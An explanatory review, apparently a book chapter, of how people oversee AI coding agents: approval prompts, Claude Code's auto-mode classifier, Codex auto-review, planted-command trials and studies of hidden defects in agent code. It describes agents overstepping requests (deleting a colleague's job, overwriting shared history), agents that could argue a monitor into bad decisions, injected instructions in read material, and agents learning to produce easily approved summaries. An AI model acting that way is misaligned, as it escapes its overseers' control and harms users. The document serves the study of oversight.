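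The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but they blocked the fewest unrequested actions. About 60% of these actions went ahead, 20 percentage points more than when people approved everything individually and 14.5 points more than with the AI reviewer. The rules let through only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, and people approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

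Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision. They had some reason to do this, because three of the four categories contained both requested and unrequested actions. A general rule about spending covers purchases the user asked for as well as ones the agent added, so "never" would also have stopped purchases the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do in general from what the user has asked it to do this time.

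## Approval prompts and automatic approval in Claude Code

Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have had to answer approval prompts, sometimes hundreds a day, in their real work rather than in an experiment like Yan's. In 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with an automated check and published data on how people had handled the prompts and how the check compared.

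### The permission modes

A permission mode determines what Claude, the AI model in Claude Code, can do without asking the user first. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* describes six modes.

| Mode | What goes ahead without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading the project's files and similar harmless steps | The user approves or refuses each one |
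| Accept edits | The same, plus changes to files in the project folder | The user approves or refuses each one |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | Claude writes a plan and edits nothing until the user approves it |
| Auto | Reading, and most changes to files in the project folder | A second AI model allows or blocks each one |
| Don't ask | Harmless steps and whatever the user has allowed in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
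| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting the user's home folder, still need approval |

Users can switch between most of these modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut, which makes this adaptable automation. They can also write rules to always allow, refuse or ask about a particular command. Refusal rules apply in every mode, including bypass.

Manual mode is at step 5 on the ten-step scale, and auto mode and bypass mode are both around step 7. The scale describes only the person's part in the work, so it does not distinguish between an agent that a second machine checks and one that nothing checks.

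### How auto mode works

In auto mode, each action goes through these steps:

1. The user's own rules come first. If one of them covers the action, it usually settles the matter. Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.
2. If no rule applies, Claude can read files and edit most files in the project folder. Programmers can usually inspect and undo such edits later.
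3. A classifier, which is a separate AI model, reviews almost everything else, mainly commands to the operating system and anything that uses the network.
4. If the classifier allows the action, it goes ahead. If not, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts come back. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

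The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. The classifier also does not see the contents of the files and web pages Claude reads, because these might contain instructions from someone else.

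Much of what auto mode does is work out what the user has authorised. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched the list, picked the job with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block that deletion because the job could have belonged to a colleague, even though the user had asked for something similar.

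Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone tells Claude not to publish any changes, the classifier treats this as a reason to block publishing. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction, so a written rule is safer for anything that must never happen.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second stage reasons about the action at more length and can overrule the objection. Anthropic tested an early version on actions from its own employees' sessions:

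| | First stage only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 ordinary actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 that went beyond the request) | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the needless blocks but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The estimate is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, asking Claude to tidy up a proposed change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

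### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for Team plan customers, and the company opened it to all users on 10 July. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from the 14th. An update on 22 October extended this default to most Claude apps on those plans from the following week.

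By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated scripts still start in Manual, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. People who had already chosen a different default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch.

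Anthropic's data on auto mode in real work come from before August, when it became the default. Many current users have it on because they never changed the setting, and they may supervise it differently from the earlier users, who had to turn it on themselves.

### How people answered the prompts

Anthropic argues that many users had stopped reading the permission prompts, a problem called approval fatigue. People get so many requests that they approve them out of habit. Users approved 97% of the prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported when it described the early version.

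A high approval rate does not prove that people were careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless and matched the request, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but rejecting a plan means something different from denying a permission prompt. A user who rejects a plan can stay in plan mode and tell Claude what to change, so many rejections may be requests for a different feature or a simpler approach. Users rarely have such preferences to express about a single command. Still, the two rates show that users do not habitually approve everything Claude presents.

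The settings people chose are stronger evidence that they found the prompts a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can delete files or send data. If these are percentages of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

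62% had also bypassed permissions at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Manual approval had therefore led many people to work with no approval step, and auto mode increases oversight for them.

Prompts can also fail because the user cannot tell what they mean. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For instance, a prompt might show a short command that runs a program but not which files the program will delete. The study covers only reported mishaps, so it does not show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

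### Careful programmers and careless approvals

An independent survey suggests that developers commonly approve agent actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they did this for seven types of action. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type, 36% for actions that used the internet or connected services, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

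Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference was not significant. People may expect to catch problems when they review the code, but the finished program may contain no trace of a database the agent deleted or a file it sent to the wrong place while writing the code.

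Two other results are evidence against the idea that people pay closer attention when the risk is higher. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine the remaining requests less closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

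Some developers may work with agents in ways that expose them to both more incidents and more prompts, which the adjustment only partly captured. This explanation is more plausible than the idea that knowing about incidents makes people careless. The answers are also self-reported. The survey ran in August and September, as auto mode was becoming the default, and about 79% of respondents used Claude Code, so some may have counted automatic approvals as their own.

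### Experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people's habits change as they use Claude Code more. Auto mode did not exist yet, so actions that ran automatically did not go through auto mode's check.

Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

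Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step while experienced ones let Claude work and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, but the settings may also explain part of the increase. In Manual mode, a user can stop a bad action by refusing the prompt. With automatic approval, the user can stop it only by interrupting, so the same objection would count as an interruption.

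Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context (32%), but 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks. People who reached 750 sessions had signed up within the previous five months, so they averaged about five sessions a day and were hardly typical.

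Stepping in when something goes wrong works well if the user can undo the damage. A programmer who notices Claude rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. If Claude has just deleted the only copy of some data, noticing a few seconds later does not help.

Anthropic concludes from these findings that laws requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter requirements, so the claim needs evidence about how well people oversee agents when they approve every action.

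### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic reports a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company. The testers worked in a specially prepared environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

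The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check alone blocked 800 and people alone blocked 6, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
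| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped by itself. Testers caught 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. The check and the testers seem to have had trouble with some of the same commands, which makes a person who clicks through prompts a weak backup for the check.

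Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But even early on, about five testers in six approved the dangerous command, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the low score. Testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened.

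The testers might not have cared because the files were not theirs and nobody would lose a day's work if the command deleted everything. Someone supervising an agent on their own company's systems has far more to lose and probably knows more about what is normal there. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, where those who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. They had no personal stake either, so low stakes alone cannot explain the testers' result. But they judged a short list of everyday actions, more than a third of which went beyond the request, while the testers judged computer commands, only one of which was dangerous. It is easier to stay alert when problems are frequent, and real use of a coding agent is closer to the testers' situation.

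The trial's score also didn't count needless blocks, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate of needless blocks comes from the earlier test, which used an earlier version of the check. Anthropic reports no such rate for the testers' sessions.

Even a check with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous (an invented figure). Out of 10,000 actions, the check would block about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so roughly four in five blocked actions would be fine. Needless blocks do little harm as long as Claude can find another way to continue, but users who review blocked actions might gradually get used to approving them too, including the dangerous ones.

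Anthropic designed the trial, built the check and benefits if people use Claude Code for longer, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Anthropic does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands, and they may have resembled the cases that the check was built to catch. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas an agent that oversteps in real work often seems to be solving the user's problem sensibly. The check missed 11% of the planted commands, compared with 17% of the real cases in the earlier test, but it had changed between the two tests.

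None of this is likely to reverse the result, because real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check. It is still uncertain how large the gap is and whether a minority of careful users do as well as the check or better.

### Harm in real sessions

To learn whether auto mode prevents harm in practice, which the trial does not show, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm Claude's actions could do, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for them. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting records from a live database.

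Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm (a score of 7 or more) that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

These figures are less convincing than the trial because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who turned on auto mode during its preview may have had more experience or safer projects. Some users also leave auto mode for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches to approving commands by hand when a session can affect live systems. If many people do this, the manual group would contain more dangerous work and look worse even if the check did nothing.

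The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged many auto-mode sessions in which the check stopped Claude from doing something dangerous, those sessions would lower the auto-mode percentage. Anthropic does not report how many sessions were in each group or what share of all sessions were flagged.

The comparison may also be biased the other way, because an auto-mode session may include more actions that could go wrong. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The comparison is consistent with the check preventing serious harm, but it can't show how much. Anthropic could have found out by changing the default for a random half of accounts first and comparing all sessions from both halves.

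The same problem affects the claim that people at companies who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Early adopters may already have been producing more.

Anthropic has also arranged for outside organisations to test the check. Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, inserted artificial dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the check, and Apollo tested it again, partly with new cases that Anthropic had not seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new cases make it less likely that Anthropic had only fixed the examples it knew about.

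A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in the material Claude reads could make it act against the user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models in auto mode. However, attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode, which left almost no attacks for the check to stop. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' resistance than of the check's effectiveness.

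### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate settings for what the agent is technically able to do and when it has to ask, which Claude Code's modes partly combine. *Agent approvals & security*, from OpenAI, explains that Codex works by default inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can edit the project's files and run commands but cannot use the network. It needs approval to act outside the sandbox. (Claude Code also offers a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.) Users can choose to have a second AI agent answer these requests for them, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes. This reviewer stops Codex after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within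 the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven it refused, so only three reached a person, compared with 720 under manual approval. In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, close to the 89% in Anthropic's trial, although the cases were different. OpenAI had the same trouble with manual approval as Anthropic, including a "sizable minority" of staff who allowed every command beginning with "python". The sandbox limits Codex without relying on anyone's judgment, but the reviewer does not check what the agent does inside it.

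### When to keep approving by hand

Despite auto mode's results, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. It described the early version as a substantial improvement for people who had been bypassing permissions, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action.

This advice makes sense if someone reviews only a short, important piece of work on a system they know well, because they would see fewer prompts and have a reason to read them. People missed most of the dangerous commands in the trial, which seems to conflict with the advice, but the trial tested nobody under those conditions, so it neither supports nor refutes the advice.

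In the survey, however, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. High stakes alone evidently do not make people careful. These developers may have had more prompts to deal with, or relied on other safeguards later in the process.

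Users can keep some decisions for themselves without leaving auto mode. They can write a rule that makes Claude Code always ask before running a particular command, such as one that publishes changes, while the classifier continues to review the rest. Some of Anthropic's customers exclude communication with other people from automatic approval. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages because he did not want Claude to communicate on his behalf.

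Better prompts might also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone and let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out the whole approach. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review. This might be because they were more careful people or because they had something concrete to check.

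In the survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when their instructions were ambiguous. Auto mode meets the first preference better than the second. Its classifier blocks many changes to live systems unless the user has asked for them, but it cannot supply a preference that the user never stated, and auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

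Before auto mode came out, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a tool in which a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Auto mode mostly asks the user only after repeated blocks, so people see far fewer requests. Zhou's tool would have kept a person involved in more of the doubtful cases without making them read hundreds of harmless ones. He abandoned it when auto mode arrived, and nobody seems to have tested whether people would read an agent's actions more carefully if they saw only the doubtful tenth.

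## Finding hidden errors in an agent's finished work

An approval prompt covers one action, but an agent's actions can each be harmless and still produce a program that gives wrong answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how often programmers notice such errors.

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they stopped checking once they knew the AI was doing a good job. Another recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, the researchers examined, among other things, how long people stay more alert after finding such an error.

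### Code that passes its checks

The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves as intermediate. Each used a coding agent to write six small functions for what could be a gym's booking system. The agent put its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. To finish a task, they had to run automatic checks and the code had to pass. The researchers had warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality, but did not show them what the checks tested.

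The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it passed the checks but had a hidden defect. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did a second round.

| Task | What the agent got wrong | Participants who fixed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
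| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Used a member's first listed request, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's status | Used the first listed reading, not the latest one | 4 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of a class if they were already on another list | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping bookings | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 |

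Overall, participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, or 39%. The rate depends too much on the task to serve as a general estimate of how many defects programmers miss.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and her co-authors separate three things that people often treat as one.

| Kind of oversight | What it means | How they measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
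| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings from 1 to 5 of their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to check | Reading the code, rereading the requirements, running the program, writing tests, questioning the agent |
| Effective | Whether the checking dealt with the defect | Fixed or not fixed |

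Someone who reruns the supplied example five times may feel thorough, but will never find the refund defect if the example has no refund in it. An employer can easily record that a programmer opened the file and ran the tests, but measuring effective oversight requires knowing where the errors are, which is why the researchers planted them.

Their measure of effective oversight leaves out the time and effort spent checking. A person who spent half an hour searching correct code for a defect would score no lower for it.

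### Where the checking went wrong

The researchers traced what each participant did with the hidden defects.

| Reached this stage | Round one (36 cases) | Round two (35 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

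(One more person in each round fixed the defect without a targeted test.)

Nearly everyone checked something, but most of the failures came from not working out what to check. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or telling the agent to "check" the code. In the task with members' charges, even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have missed the defect. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

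Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they had produced such evidence. In five of the other nine, the output showed the defect, but the participant did not realise what it meant.

Some participants also had the agent check its own work. One asked it to write tests and then ran them, which helps only if the person knows what the tests cover. Another participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixed-case input, and found the defect.

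The success rate rose from 27.8% in round one to 51.4% in round two, even though people were no more likely to do extra checks. The gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant after the researchers accounted for differences between tasks, but the gain in task-specific testing was not. Seeing their results probably helped. One participant who failed a task that had seemed to go well suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped, and the study had no comparison group that did the second round without seeing results.

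Programmers at work seldom learn quickly that a change they approved was wrong. The defect may turn up months later, for example when a customer disputes a bill, and someone else may fix it.

### Confidence, time and skill

When participants failed to fix a hidden defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. In round one, average confidence was 4.30 for solutions they had fixed and 4.12 for those they had not, so the ratings were almost useless for telling the two apart. This may be partly because participants rated their confidence after deciding to hand over the code, and anyone with serious doubts could have kept working.

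*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the same problem with a different task. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition that should always hold, such as that a total is never negative. The study's 86 programmers accurately judged 74% of correct AI-written assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident about both. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

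Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people in the hidden-defect experiment fixed one defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But finding a defect would make a person feel thorough, so the rating might be much less useful as a warning before the code is released.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairing the code, so the gap does not mean that those who missed the defect would have caught it with another five minutes.

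People who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing than those who didn't (62% vs. 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that measures reviewers' attention by keystrokes could therefore misclassify careful work as inattention.

Eye movements and body signals were poor markers of success. Across all participants, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute in successful tasks, but the pattern reversed among the 16 who had one success and one failure. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not reliably differ between successes and failures, and the pulse sensor in the smart glasses was too noisy to use. The measurements were averaged over whole tasks, which could hide a brief lapse or a moment of alarm.

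Programming skill predicted success. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents was not associated with success. People who often delegate to agents may get better at giving instructions without learning to spot errors in the result. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so they can end up responsible for an agent's code that they feel sure about but cannot check.

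### After a visible failure

Overall, a visible failure didn't seem to make participants more suspicious of the agent's next piece of work. They fixed 38.9% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it.

The timing appeared to matter, however. When the hidden defect came immediately after the visible failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 (9.1%), a difference that was just significant (p = 0.046). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that failure briefly restores attention and that a single success undoes this.

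They call the evidence suggestive, which is fair. The 11 cases came from six people, who always met the hidden defect at the end of a round, when they might have been tired. The tasks also differed between the groups, although the result held after adjusting for difficulty. If people had simply stopped being extra careful, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39%, the rate before a visible failure. The fall to 9% is probably partly due to chance or to who was in the group.

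The agent's mistakes were scripted, so a newer model would not have changed what participants saw. Current agents would rarely make such simple mistakes in short functions. Their mistakes are more likely to be in large projects, where they would be harder to find because reviewers have far more code to read and defects are probably much rarer than one task in three. On the other hand, some participants said they put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

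### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this problem gets worse with use, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and add that a user has to simultaneously pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of plans and actions, and judge each request for approval.

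It is a position paper with no new experiment, and some steps have much better support than others.

| Step in the argument | Support |
| --- | --- |
| People who supervise automation lose track of what is happening | Decades of research on older systems, including the supervision of drones |
| People lose skills they hand over to AI | An observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies, research on critical thinking, and users' own accounts |
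| Developers take shortcuts when they review an agent's work | Interviews with developers |
| Overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them | An inference from the steps above |
| Careless approvals teach agents to invite more of them | An inference, which the paper calls a "potential" feedback loop |

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports the interviews with 17 experienced developers. Besides reviewing finished code, they set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work. According to Mitchell and her co-authors, some treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The hidden-defect experiment shows why that assumption is risky. But interviews at one point in time can't show that the developers used to be more careful.

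Some of the other evidence is weaker than it sounds. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but doing less of the writing might cause this without any lasting loss of ability. Two of the accounts that describe supervising AI as dull come from a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post.

The feedback loop would start when a tired user approves a plan because it reads well. The developer would count the approval as a success and train the agent on it. The agent would then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, making the next user even less likely to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it, but only if developers trained on approvals without checking whether the approved work was any good. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened to an agent.

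The hidden-defect experiment supports one part of their argument but not another. Skilled programmers found more defects, so people who lose programming skill because agents do the programming will probably become worse reviewers. But if overseeing agents itself made people worse reviewers, frequent users of agents should have done worse than others, and they did not. With only 36 participants, who rated their own experience, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

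### What developers and employers could do

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them.

| Who would act | Remedy | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Deliberate pauses | Users record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" |
| Developers | Fewer and better decisions | Limits on what the agent does alone, related changes in one batch, automatic checks of anything that needs no judgement |
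| Developers | Monitoring the reviewer | Watching for falling review times or fewer rejections, planting known errors |
| Employers | Training | Regular work without AI, practice in judging AI output and noticing one's own fatigue |
| Employers | Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts |
| Employers | The reviewer's position | Relevant expertise, no personal benefit from approval, no targets that reward speed |

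They recommend using several of these together. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may try to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully. For example, a programmer whose employer records review times could leave a file open without reading it.

They answer three alternative views:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while following a changing plan. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This shows that oversight is harder than searching the web, but not that people are unable to learn it. Participants in the hidden-defect experiment nearly doubled their success rate within one session. Whether people adapt at work may depend on whether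 they ever hear about the errors they missed.
- **Better explanations and records will solve the problem.** Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or create unjustified trust. No display can give a reviewer expertise or a rest.
- **Well-aligned AI will not need oversight.** They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while people are using agents now. Training on users' preferences would not be enough either, because users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

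As a more immediate alternative, a separate AI model could do much of the reviewing. In Anthropic's trial, the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Mitchell and colleagues give this option little attention and include automatic checks only for properties that require no judgement.

### Better summaries

A summary of an agent's work could help people find errors without reading everything. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Microsoft researchers tested three kinds of summary with 12 people, who had to decide whether an agent had answered questions correctly. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different questions, so the ranking is uncertain. People often accepted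 a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which might explain why the flowchart did badly.

The researchers then added the list to the agent's full record and linked each item to its evidence. In a within-subject experiment, another 12 people judged answers correctly 35 times out of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary record and 37 times out of 48 (77.1%) with the new display. When they found an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary record and 230 with the new display.

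But when participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7, against 3.6). The green ticks may have contributed, because the display showed one even when the agent had wrongly judged a requirement to be met, which made the mistake more convincing. The researchers also wrote the annotations by hand, and software might write them less well.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) tested a diagram of a program's parts that highlights what an agent has changed. Sixteen developers extended an unfamiliar program, half with the diagram and half with only the chat. The two groups scored about the same on the main test of understanding (medians of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16), and all their programs passed the supplied tests. The developers with the diagram kept a steady pace, while the others took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on later tasks than on their first. The diagram group also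 trusted the agent slightly less. The experiment did not measure whether they would have caught a hidden error, so the lower trust could be an improvement or needless doubt.

### Deliberate pauses

Pauses have a mixed record, and one of the most relevant results may contain a mistake. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* compared four groups, which had questions about the assumptions in an AI's plan, "what if" questions, both or neither. When the researchers adjusted the results, the groups' order of accuracy reversed, and the group with assumption questions went from most to least accurate.

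The adjusted analysis also indicates that people judged faulty work more accurately than sound work. The raw results show the reverse, yet the researchers describe the two as consistent. These discrepancies would make sense if the statistical model predicted wrong judgements and the researchers read its output as predicting right ones.

In that case, the assumption questions would have cut the odds of a wrong judgement by about half compared with no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). If the published reading is correct, the questions did harm. Until someone checks the analysis, the experiment is poor evidence for either conclusion.

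Even useful pauses would become tiresome at every step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing them at selected decisions and counting the extra defects reviewers find there. That count would show whether a pause is worth the interruption, while a reviewer's opinion of the pause may not.

### Planted errors

Planting errors is an established way to test attention. Airport security systems, for example, add artificial images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with 55 programming students. The students' code assistant suggested one line at a time, and occasionally the line was deliberately wrong, such as one that decreased a counter the student needed to increase.

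Students who more often accepted suggestions with a single key press were much more likely to accept the wrong suggestions planted to test their attention (a rank correlation of 0.73). This is partly expected, since a student who accepts every suggestion will also accept the planted ones. Rejecting the planted suggestions was only weakly related to finishing the exercise correctly.

The students did not know about the planted errors, and the experiment did not test whether such errors make people more careful. Round two of the hidden-defect experiment gives some reason to hope they do, because participants improved after seeing what they had missed. An employer who planted errors would have to tell reviewers which ones they missed and make sure none reached a customer.

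### Targeted review and automated reviewers

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could show what a passing check establishes and which requirements it does not cover. They have not tested this, but it fits their results well, since most failures happened before people had any evidence of the defect. This display would also differ from Microsoft's ticks, provided it showed which requirements had a relevant test rather than which ones the agent counted as met.

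AI can also search for errors first, so that people see only the work it flags. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) gave a coding agent 300 short programs to review. The agent accepted none of the 157 faulty programs, but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). If only one program in twenty were faulty, more than three-quarters of its rejections would be false alarms. In 168 cases, the agent ran only its own corrected version of the program, so a person could not treat its test results as evidence about the original.

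Reviewers built for one kind of work may do better. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system whose checks stopped 64 of 65 defects planted in scientific code, such as confusing degrees with radians. Eleven of the defects came from objections the system had raised in earlier work, which made the test somewhat easier. During the actual research, a person reported an indexing error in older, human-written code that the system treated as trusted.

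## What European law asks of human oversight

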